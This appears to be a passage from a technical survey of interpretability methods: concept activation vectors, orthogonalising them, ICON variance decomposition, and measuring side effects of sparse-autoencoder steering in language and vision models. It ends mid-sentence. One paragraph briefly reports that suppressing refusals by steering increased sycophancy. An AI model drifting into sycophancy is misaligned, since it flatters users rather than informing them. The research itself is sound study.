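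CAVs can also depend on where the concept appears in the examples. In a convolutional network, a layer's activation is a grid with a list of numbers at each position, so one can divide the CAV into the same grid and compute the length of each piece. Nicolson and colleagues call these lengths spatial norms. When the examples had stripes only on the left, the norms were large on the left. This dependence can be useful for testing whether a class is sensitive to a concept's location. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while the one for "stripes on the right" often did not differ from the null.

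### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a ResNet50 that detects melanoma with an AUROC of 0.91 (the probability that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one). They tested 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, and three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. With random pictures as negatives, the probes for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. With pictures that dermatologists had labelled "absent" for the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%, still below the 80–90% for the shortcuts.

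With the "absent" negatives, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the CAV for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Their cosine was only 0.11, but the "regular" CAV's cosines with all the others were zero or negative. This was probably because both concepts were contrasted with the same pictures without vascular structures, so both CAVs partly represented the presence of vascular structures. The pattern disappeared with random negatives. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already found that explanations depend on the choice of example pictures, and here changing only the negatives changed how similar the CAVs were. The TCAV scores still looked plausible, since many were consistent across layers and irregular features scored high for the malignant class, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could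 give meaningful TCAV scores.

The shortcut concepts had better probes, but their results were also unclear. The influence of "ruler" was positive in one layer and negative in another, although probe accuracy in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. The evidence for "dark corners" was weak. I think this case is a warning against trusting scores because they look plausible, since someone who saw only the TCAV results would probably have concluded that the network uses the same concepts as a dermatologist.

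### Forcing the vectors apart

Erogullari and colleagues tried to remove the overlap. They fitted mean-difference CAVs for 40 attributes in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, on two networks trained to detect blond hair. The cosine matrix had two large blocks, one for attributes associated with women and one for those associated with men, and it resembled the matrix of label correlations. For example, "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" had similar vectors. They also used FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds, and gave each type of beak a 70% chance of appearing with one type of tail.

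They summarise the overlap of concept i with n − 1 others in an orthogonality score:

Oᵢ = 1 − (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)|

A concept with cosines of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.3 to three others scores 1 − (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.6. Because the score uses an average, it can be high even when two concepts have very similar directions. If one of 40 concepts has a cosine of 0.9 with another and 0 with the rest, its score is 1 − 0.9/39 ≈ 0.98.

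To separate the vectors, they added a penalty to the loss used to fit the CAVs:

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains their pairwise cosines, and I is the identity matrix. Two CAVs with a cosine of 0.8 add 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 to the squared term. A second version gives chosen pairs a larger weight, and neither version changes the network.

After 300 rounds of fitting, the CAVs were nearly or completely orthogonal. Their mean AUROC for detecting the concepts usually rose at first, then settled slightly below its starting value. Among individual concepts, "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most. With values of α between 0.0001 and 1, CAVs fitted from scratch became orthogonal and detected concepts slightly better than without the penalty, but much larger values made detection drastically worse.

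The orthogonal vectors also steered better. In an image generator, adding the ordinary "necktie" vector to a face also produced a moustache and eyeglasses, while the orthogonal vector mostly added the necktie. Those were a few chosen pictures, and a controlled test gives stronger evidence. The researchers stamped a date on 40% of the blond training pictures and 0.5% of the others, so that the network learned to use the date as a shortcut for recognising blond hair. They also made a white box correlate with the date by adding it to half of the dated pictures and a tenth of the rest. Suppressing the ordinary date vector improved accuracy only slightly on dated test pictures and substantially reduced it on clean ones, whereas suppressing the orthogonal vector gave good accuracy on both.

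### Does this reveal the network's structure or replace it?

Whether making the concept vectors orthogonal helps depends on where their overlap came from. In the example with 80% co-occurrence, the network's directions are orthogonal and only the mean differences overlap, so making the vectors orthogonal recovers the network's directions. But if the network's directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the analyst has found them exactly, the same step introduces an error. The closest orthogonal pair is (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). Moving an activation by the new "striped" vector raises stripes by 1.19 and lowers hooves by 0.40, whereas the original vector left hooves unchanged. The cosine ends up at 0 in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from the final matrix which one occurred.

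Researchers disagree about which case is typical. Kim and colleagues expected related concepts to overlap and made use of the overlap by also fitting relative CAVs, which contrast stripes directly with dots and meshes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats overlapping directions as undesirable but notes that some overlap may be inherent, since toxic text usually has negative sentiment. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) divides a concept's direction into a part common to all settings and a part specific to one. It uses exact orthogonality as an idealisation to do this, without assuming that the network's true directions are orthogonal. It cites as motivation the finding in *Toy Models of Superposition* that correlated features tend to get orthogonal directions. If large networks behave like the small ones in that study, much of the overlap between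 co-occurring concepts comes from the fitting, which supports Erogullari and colleagues' position.

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, measured how much of the overlap between concept directions comes from co-occurrence. They trained small networks (adapters) on the outputs of a frozen model that matches images with captions, then fitted directions for 256 concepts in the resulting 256-dimensional space. Directions computed as mean differences had a root-mean-square cosine of 0.171, where random directions would give about 0.06. When they instead regressed the activations on all 256 labels at once, so that each direction is the effect of one concept with the others held fixed, the cosine fell to 0.111. Co-occurrence therefore explained a good part of the overlap but not all of it.

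They also tested whether the directions can be added. For each of 278 test pictures, they combined the readings for ten of its attributes and checked whether the picture ranked among the five best matches. It did 57.5% of the time with the regressed directions, 65.7% with the closest orthogonal set, and 72.8% after they retrained the adapters to reduce the overlap. Orthogonal vectors can therefore be useful on unchanged activations. Retraining gave the largest gain, but it changed the activations, so the result no longer describes the original model. Mean differences remained best at detecting single concepts, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.868 for the retrained version.

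I think orthogonalised vectors are best treated as tools for steering and judged by how they change the network's behaviour. The date experiment is good evidence of such a change because the penalty didn't involve the classifier's accuracy. But the researchers had created the link between date and box themselves, so separating the two was clearly right. It's much less clear that "beard" and "male" should have orthogonal vectors. An explanation of the network should report the cosines between the vectors from before the penalty was applied.

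### Dividing the credit among many concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that orthogonalisation treats one symptom of a deeper problem, which is that probes and CAVs examine one concept at a time. Their method takes all the labelled concepts together, along with the outcome that the network predicts, and asks how much of a layer's variance each one explains given the rest. It has two steps:

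1. Partial least squares finds a weighted sum of the layer's units and a weighted sum of the concepts that have the largest possible covariance. It subtracts this pair from the data and repeats, until a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between units and concepts.
2. For each pair, ICON ranks the concepts by their squared weights and enters them one by one into a regression that predicts the weighted sum of units. Each concept gets credit only for the variance it adds to those before it.

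ICON then scales the credits by each pair's share of the layer's variance and adds them up. The concepts' shares and an unexplained remainder sum to 1, so the shares can be compared across layers.

For example, suppose a weighted sum of units has a correlation of 0.8 with sex and 0.5 with income, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.6. Examined separately, sex explains 64% of the variance and income 25%. ICON enters sex first and gives it 64%. The two together explain 64.06%, so income gets 0.06%. If income had entered first, it would have received 25% and sex 39%. The data don't determine how to divide the shared part, and Rane and colleagues give it to the stronger concept to avoid false alarms. A weaker concept can therefore lose credit even if the network uses it.

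They first tested ICON on simulated images with 100 labelled concepts, only 15 of which influenced the image. Their error measure runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. In the last two hidden layers, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, one alternative was slightly better. As irrelevant concepts became more correlated with relevant ones, their importance according to a linear probe rose 8- to 12-fold, while their importance according to ICON hardly changed. The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the ground truth and ICON's scores are both shares of variance, while probe and CAV scores are not. The 15 influential concepts were also independent of each other, so the simulation provides little evidence about correlated concepts that both matter.

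In the next test, the researchers trained skin-cancer classifiers after inserting a microscope-lens artifact into 0% to 90% of the melanoma training pictures. Across this range, the share of importance that ICON assigned to the artifact at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. They then examined the clean network, trained without the artifact, using test pictures in which the artifact's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON assigned the artifact less than 1% of the importance, whereas the probe assigned it up to 12%. In early layers, ICON correctly detected the artifact in both clean and affected networks, since the pictures contained it, but only the affected networks carried it through to the prediction. The 43% share does not measure the effect on accuracy, which the artifact raised by only 7 percentage points in the most affected network.

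Rane and colleagues also examined two networks trained on brain scans. The first distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex, while the probe also ranked body mass index and other health measures highly. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance, which supports ICON's result. The second network predicted age with a mean error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77% of its output to age and under 1% to the other concepts, and left 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status first after age. A separate test checked whether the prediction still tracked a concept after accounting for age and seven other concepts. It found small dependencies for only the three concepts ICON ranked highest after age, and none for employment status.

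ICON can't find a shortcut that nobody has labelled, and it may miss one that the network encodes nonlinearly. Both cases add to the unexplained share, which was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of the skin-cancer networks. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's results with targeted tests, and they did this themselves by retraining.

### How the check goes wrong

| Problem | How it shows |
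|---|---|
| The probe has not learned the concept | Accuracy on held-out pictures is close to chance |
| The CAV is mostly noise | CAVs for one concept, fitted on separate halves of the examples, have a low cosine |
| The negative examples define the concept | Cosines change with the negative set, or a concept's nearest neighbour is its opposite |
| The examples share a location | Spatial norms are uneven, or randomly flipping the pictures changes the probe's accuracy |
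| The layers disagree | TCAV scores lie above the null in one layer and below it in another |
| The CAV includes a correlated concept | Importance drops once the analysis includes the other concept |
| An average hides an entangled pair | The mean orthogonality score is high but the matrix contains a cosine near 1 or −1 |
| No nonlinear step follows the layer | Every single CAV has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1, because the gradient is the same for all inputs |

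Noise in the estimated vectors limits how large the cosine between two concepts can be. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 concepts in language models. In one model, "warmth vs coldness" had a cosine of 0.943 with "empathy vs indifference", while its median cosine with all other concepts was 0.163. To judge whether concepts with such similar vectors can be told apart, the paper fits each vector twice, on separate halves of the data. If the two fits have a cosine of only 0.9 for each of two concepts, a cosine of 0.85 between the concepts is nearly as high as it could be if they were identical.

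*α-TCAV* (2026) reports that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of examples N grows, but that the variance of its TCAV score doesn't necessarily fall in the same way. The score depends only on the signs of the directional derivatives, so if these are close to zero for most zebra photographs, a tiny rotation of the CAV can move the score from near 1 to near 0. The size of the derivatives is therefore worth checking along with the score.

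## Checking whether changing one concept changes others

Steering one concept can change others even when their directions are separate, so the direct test is to steer one concept and measure all the others. Mueller and colleagues ran this test on language models in December 2025, using sentences whose concepts they knew exactly. As mentioned earlier, they found that the effects were additive but not selective.

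### The procedure

1. Collect examples labelled for several concepts, including cases where each concept changes and the others stay the same.
2. Train a probe for each concept on the network's last layer, and check that it is at chance on the other concepts.
3. Choose a feature or concept vector for each concept.
4. Steer each one alone and record the change in every concept's log-odds. This gives a matrix with a row for each steered feature and a column for each concept.
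5. Compute selectivity from the rows and independence from the columns.
6. Steer the features in pairs and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects.
7. Repeat at several strengths, and with random directions as a control.

Mueller and colleagues got the examples for step 1 from a grammar that generates sentences at random. It produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They could raise the correlation between "science" and "positive" in the training data from 0 to 1 by repeating some sentences more often than others.

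The researchers used two language models, the very small Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, and trained several types of SAE on the models' activations. ReLU and Top-K SAEs are the standard types. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences. They trained the SSAEs on each model's last layer and the other SAEs on its middle layer. For comparison, they also trained probes and used public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

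### How well the features detect the concepts

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether single features track single concepts. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", one finds the feature whose strength correlates most with the label. One then averages these correlations, first over each concept's values and then over the concepts. An MCC of 1 means every concept value has a feature that correlates perfectly with it. Because it is an average, the MCC can hide individual failures, as the mean orthogonality score can.

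*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that MCC can also be misleadingly high. If the concepts are strongly correlated in the test data, MCC approaches 1 even when the features mix them. Random features can also score well when there are many features and few examples, since one will probably match a label by chance. Mueller and colleagues avoided the first problem by keeping the concepts uncorrelated in the test set. They reduced the second by choosing the features on the training set and measuring the correlations on the test set.

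The probes had clearly higher MCCs than the SAEs until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs had the highest scores among the methods that don't use labels, and the SSAEs' score stayed steady even at a correlation of 1. The public SAEs did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences. Results were similar when the researchers correlated "past tense" with "passive voice" instead.

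To find out why the SAEs' scores were far from ideal, they used four scores from a framework called DCI-ES. A classifier predicts each concept from all the features, and the importance of feature i for concept j goes into a table, so that each concept's importances sum to 1. The two main scores are

disentanglement of feature i = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

completeness of concept j = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ

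Here R is the table, and P is the same table with each feature's row rescaled to sum to 1. The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts for disentanglement and the number of features for completeness, so both scores run from 0 to 1. A feature with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 across three concepts has a disentanglement of 0.42, while one that matters for only one concept scores 1. A concept that depends equally on ten out of 1,000 features has a completeness of 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The other two scores are informativeness and explicitness. Informativeness is the accuracy of a probe trained on the features, and explicitness is high if a simple probe is enough.

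All the SAE types scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Most features therefore responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. Mueller and colleagues estimated how many features each concept was spread over by training probes that could use only k features. Accuracy generally stopped improving at about ten features, but for ReLU SAEs it was still rising beyond that.

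These scores could be misleading for two reasons. *Who Guards the Guardians?* found that disentanglement can be inflated when there are more features than concepts, as is normal for an SAE. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) objects that such scores assume the factors are known and have one dimension each, which isn't true of concepts in natural data. In generated sentences the factors are known, but they may not have one dimension each, so some of the low completeness may only mean that "science" needs more than one dimension.

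### What steering changed

Because disentanglement was high, Mueller and colleagues expected steering a feature to change only that feature's concept. If steering failed, they expected the concept to stay unchanged, since other features also represented it.

For each concept value, they took the feature with the highest correlation and set it to five times its maximum strength in the training data. They also added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that any change came from the steering. A probe on the last layer then measured the change in log-odds. If Sᵢⱼ is the change in concept value j after steering the feature for value i, then

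selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of concept i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Both sums include only the values of *other* concepts. If i is "news", they leave out "science" and "fantasy", which should become less likely when "news" becomes more likely.

The following matrix is an invented example with one value per concept:

| Steered feature | Voice | Tense | Sentiment | Selectivity |
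|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4/2 = 2 |
| Tense | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| Sentiment | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Independence | 4/2.5 = 1.6 | 3/3 = 1 | 5/2.5 = 2 | |

Sentiment has the least selective feature (1.25) but is the most independent concept (2). Steering sentiment also affects voice and tense, whereas steering voice or tense has little effect on sentiment. Selectivity is the relevant measure for someone who wants to edit sentiment alone, and independence is the relevant one for someone who wants to edit other concepts without changing sentiment.

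Independence also depends on how strongly the other features are steered. If stronger steering doubled the sentiment feature's row to (4, 4, 10), its selectivity would still be 1.25, but the independence of voice would fall from 1.6 to 4/4.5 ≈ 0.89. Five times the maximum is a different amount for each feature, so a low independence score may partly result from steering one other feature very strongly.

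These are the mean scores that Mueller and colleagues found, with the correlation between "science" and "positive" in the SAE's training data in the second column:

| SAE type | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
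| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Contrary to expectation, steering generally raised the target concept. The main problem was that it also changed other concepts. Some features were much more selective than average, with selectivities of up to 1.29. Raising the correlation in the training data did not consistently worsen the scores, so correlated training data can't be the main cause.

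Selectivity is the intended effect divided by the sum of the side effects on all the values of the other concepts. For a sentiment feature, there are eight of these values (two voices, two tenses and four domains). A selectivity of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the effect was intended, and 1 is not a perfect score, since a feature without side effects would have infinite selectivity. At 0.3, the side effects add up to 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times the intended effect, so the average side effect is about 0.42 times as large as the intended one. At 0.84, the best mean in the table, it would be about 0.15 times as large. If every other value changed as much as the target, the selectivity would be 1/8 = 0.125.

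The score also falls as the list of concepts grows. With 100 other values instead of eight, the same average side effect of 0.42 would give a selectivity of about 0.02. Scores from datasets with different numbers of concepts are therefore not comparable, and it's safer to report the average side effect as well. A shift in tense also counts twice, because the log-odds of "past" and "present" change by equal and opposite amounts.

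Steering sentiment may have also changed tense, despite good MCC and DCI-ES scores, because these metrics test the SAE's encoder, while steering adds the decoder's direction, which may contain some information about tense. Another possibility is that the direction represents only sentiment, but later layers link the two concepts. A probe for tense on the steered layer could help distinguish these cases, since it would detect a change in the first case but not in the second.

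### Side effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also steered features in pairs, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. For each pair, they compared the combined change in log-odds with the sum of the changes from steering each feature alone. The R² between the combined change and this sum was 0.98 to 1.00 for every SAE type, model and correlation, so the features were almost perfectly disjoint. If the matrix above came from such features, steering voice and tense together would raise sentiment by 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

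Part of this result follows from the method. Steering two features adds two vectors to the activation, so any interaction has to arise in later layers. The SSAEs were trained on the last layer, where the probe also is. If the researchers also steered there, no layers followed, and the effects on a linear probe's scores would add by construction. The result is more informative for the ReLU and Top-K SAEs, because they work on the middle layer.

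Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report what looks like a counterexample. In Qwen3-1.7B, they suppressed three features with nearly orthogonal directions, related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength turned these texts into sentence templates filled with placeholders. The combined change to the activations was about twice as large as each single change, so they also tested random directions that distorted the activations as much as the combination did. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 completions with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the size of the change doesn't explain the damage.

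The two findings may still be compatible, since effects that add in log-odds need not add in probabilities. Suppose a sensible next word starts with log-odds of 5 and each suppression lowers them by 2. The word's probability is then 95% after one suppression and 27% after all three. An R² near 1 on a probe's log-odds is therefore not enough to predict what a model will write.

### Features that detect and features that control

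Choosing features by correlation may also have put steering at a disadvantage. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. They find the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a feature's direction promotes most when translated directly into the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the model becomes to produce one of the 20.

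They computed both scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers often had high input scores but output scores near zero, while features in the last third often had the reverse. Few features scored high on both. For example, a feature for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

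Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores and improved steering two- to threefold over published results on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Their own unfiltered baseline was higher than the published one, so the improvement over it was smaller. The score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

This distinction matters for Mueller and colleagues' results because they steered mainly middle layers, where Arad and colleagues found low values of both scores. They therefore repeated the test, using gradients to choose features by their estimated effect on the final probe. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. This is strong evidence that the side effects weren't caused by choosing features that merely detect concepts. A feature with a high output score controls something, but it may also control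 other things.

Steering only one feature out of about ten could be another handicap. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice, and that other features close to the probe's direction often steer about as well. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set a group of features for one class to zero, usually 20, and check whether that class's probe gets worse while the other probes don't. This tests more strictly than steering whether the group contains the whole concept, because strengthening a few features can change a model's behaviour even if many others also carry the concept. Of the seven SAE types they compared, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, generally separated concepts best.

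### Changing one attribute of a city

Setting a feature to five times its maximum produces activations that no sentence would. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces a feature's value with the one it has for a different input. Suppose the candidate feature represents a city's continent. When the model completes "Paris is in the continent of", replacing the feature's value with the one it has in a sentence about Tokyo should change the answer to "Asia". When the model completes "People in Paris speak", the same replacement should leave the answer as "French".

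The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. Its scores are

Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to the second entity's value

Iso = share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso)/2

Huang and colleagues compared methods on Llama2-7B, using entities absent from the training data. Replacing the whole activation gave a Disentangle score of 40.5%, and using an SAE gave 48.6%. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions that produce the desired change when swapped, scored 56.5%. Multi-task DAS, which also penalises changes in other attributes, scored 60.1%. It scored 65.6% when the entities were in the training data but the prompts were new.

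A method that changes nothing would score about 50% on this test, and the SAE did no better. Such a method has a Cause near 0 and an Iso near 1, because the test generally uses prompts that the model answers correctly. Huang and colleagues note that SAEs are at a disadvantage because they don't reconstruct activations perfectly; Mueller and colleagues added this reconstruction error back. Huang and colleagues also chose the SAE's features with a classifier, so they may have picked features that detect an attribute without controlling it.

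Later SAEs do better on a version of the test in SAEBench, which trains a mask to choose the features to swap. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) reported a Cause of about 0.70 and an Iso of about 0.74 for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. This result is well above what doing nothing would achieve, although about a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same changed. The model, the SAEs and the choice of features all differ from the 2024 experiment, so it isn't clear which of them caused the improvement.

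All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. That the same pairs were difficult for every method suggests that the cause lies in Llama2-7B itself. But some entanglement came from the method. Intervening on DAS's feature for continent also changed the timezone 62% of the time, and multi-task DAS removed most such effects. Separation also depended on the layer. For multi-task DAS's "country" feature, Iso rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16. When *MIB* (2025) reused the task on Gemma-2-2B, swapping the full activation again failed to separate the attributes, but DAS found a usable signal in the middle layers.

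### Objections and tests on larger models

Mueller and colleagues tested only four concepts, each with a few fixed values, in sentences much less varied than ordinary text. They acknowledge this and say their experiment is meant to show why and when steering fails, while larger benchmarks are better for measuring how often. Side effects also appear with more natural text. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steered safety-related behaviours, such as refusing requests, and measured the effect on other behaviours. For example, suppressing refusals increased sycophancy. Social behaviours and moral judgement changed most, by more than 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% on the other models, while reasoning changed by less than 2%.

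A more serious objection is that selectivity measured only at five times the maximum may not hold for weaker steering. Selectivity would not depend on strength if all effects grew in proportion to it, but stronger steering can also change the kind of effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature that seemed to stand for disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of Qwen's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to 0%, and at half that strength the model sometimes wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. Steering in random directions at comparable strength also made the text less varied, so some apparent side effects may be general damage.

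The probes are a related weakness. Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe was at chance on the other concepts, but only on unsteered sentences. Strong steering can move an activation far from anything in the probe's training data, and a linear probe will still return a large change in log-odds. The few generated texts they show suggest that the effects are partly real. Given "Once upon a time,", Gemma steered towards "science" generated a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on data where science was always positive, the story was about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition. But Pythia-70M's text was repetitive even without steering, so it is hard to confirm the probe's results by reading it.

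Later tests on larger models measure side effects in other ways. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models, up to Llama-3.1-8B. He added each feature's direction at a strength of only 1 and counted how many features in a later layer changed, relative to the size of the effect on the output. This method avoids strong steering and probes, but the count doesn't show whether a changed feature belongs to an unrelated concept or is a proper consequence of the steering. Duan also found that side effects are partly predictable from properties such as how crowded the directions around a feature are. On new text, features he predicted to be clean had fewer side effects in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but the benefit was partial in Gemma-2-2B and not statistically clear in Pythia-70M. An analyst can therefore use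 these properties to screen features, but still has to steer them to confirm their side effects.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, used a language model instead of probes to judge the generated text. They tested concepts with many values, such as animals and days of the week, on four models up to Gemma-3-27B. Their score runs from 0 to 2 and combines whether the concept is present, how fluent the text is, how well it follows the prompt and how varied the values are. On Gemma-3-1B, groups of SAE features averaged 0.99, while affine subspaces (flat regions centred on the average activation for the concept) averaged 1.54 to 1.59. For days of the week on Gemma-3-27B, the SAE features scored 1.31 and the subspaces 1.76 to 1.84. Mueller and colleagues may therefore have made steering look worse by using one direction for each value of a concept like domain. But MAxBench does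 not measure whether steering towards animals also changes the tense, so it can't show that subspaces are more selective.

Larger models may not be easier to steer selectively. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) measured how specifically steering promoted each of 24 concepts, such as Paris and Tokyo, in models of different sizes. It found no significant trend with size under any of four combinations of measurement choices. An initial analysis had suggested a trend, but it used fewer concepts and a weaker measure of specificity.

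Some side effects reflect links that the network has learned, like the earlier one between stripes and hooves. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trained language models to link two behaviours, then steered only the first. The second never appeared without steering, but with steering it appeared in up to 60%, 70% and 90% of responses in three test cases. Steering a model without this training did not produce the second behaviour.

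## Checking the independence built into sparse autoencoders

The usual SAE loss is based on the assumption that the concepts in one word or image patch are independent of those in its neighbours, so an SAE's features may look independent only because of its training. This check tests whether a network's activations violate that assumption and whether the violation matters for the explanation.

### How the loss assumes independence

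*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) interprets SAE training on language models as statistical inference, which makes the assumption explicit. The code zₜ is the list of feature strengths at position t, and D is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions.

1. Suppose that each activation is its reconstruction plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The probability of activation xₜ, given the code, is then proportional to exp(−‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖²/2σ²).
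2. Suppose also that, before one sees the activation, small strengths are more probable than large ones: p(zₜ) is proportional to exp(−(λ/2σ²) Σⱼ |zₜⱼ|). This is the prior.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the code given the activation is proportional to the product of these two expressions. Its negative logarithm, multiplied by 2σ², is ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zₜⱼ| plus a constant. That is the SAE loss, so the code with the lowest loss is also the most probable one.
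4. The penalty for a whole text is a sum over positions. The exponential of a sum is a product, so p(z₁, …, z_T) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_T).

Under this prior, the concepts at one word are independent of those at the next. An SAE's encoder only approximates the most probable code, but this doesn't change which codes have a low loss. A Top-K SAE also limits the number of active features at each position separately.

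For an image, the positions are patches. Suppose stripes cover four patches. If one "striped" feature has strength 1 in each of them, the penalty is 4λ. If four near-copies of the feature take one patch each, the penalty is also 4λ, so the loss has no reason to prefer the single feature. Nor does it matter where the patches are. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* proves that if one shuffles the patches' activations and shuffles the codes in the same way, the loss stays exactly the same. (Shuffling the photograph itself is different, because the network would then compute other activations.)

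However, the prior does not force neighbouring codes to be independent. If neighbouring activations are similar, their codes will usually be similar too, whatever the prior. The prior matters mainly when several codes fit the activations about equally well, as with the four near-copies.

### Neighbouring words

Lubana and colleagues tested the independence assumption on two language models. They projected each activation onto the activations of the preceding tokens and found that 500 tokens of context explained up to 80% of its variance. Any 500 vectors would explain some variance in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so not all of the 80% reflects context. But the correlations between positions also changed along the text, unlike those in an artificial signal with constant statistics.

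Activations also varied along more dimensions later in the text, while in the artificial signal the number of dimensions stayed nearly constant. This growth conflicts with a second consequence of the prior, that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution everywhere in the text. Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE can activate no more features than the local number of dimensions, it must assign different sets of features to some activations that are very close together.

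Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that an attention layer can predict from the preceding words and a new part that an ordinary SAE describes. Only the new part has to be independent over time. They measured how similar the resulting codes were to the slow-changing and fast-changing halves of the activations' variation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 on the slow half and 0.18 on the fast half. Three ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 on the slow half and 0.54 on the fast half. Ordinary SAEs therefore represent what is new at each word better than what persists, such as the current event in a story.

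The predictable part scores high partly because the method looks for such a part. An intervention provides more independent evidence. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, then replaced the final word's representation with that of another node. When they used the predictable part for this replacement, the model's predictions changed as the graph implies for four of nine target nodes. No other code they tested could do this, though four of nine is a modest success.

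### Neighbouring patches

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* makes a similar argument for images, using DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. Patches in the same photograph resemble each other because they share a subject. To control for this, the paper predicts a patch's activation from its neighbours and, separately, from the same number of random patches in that image. The neighbours explained more variance. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last.

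The paper's Spatial-SAE therefore writes each patch's code as a sum of a smooth part s, which neighbouring patches tend to share, and a local part r for boundaries and small objects. Besides the usual sparsity penalties, the loss contains the term

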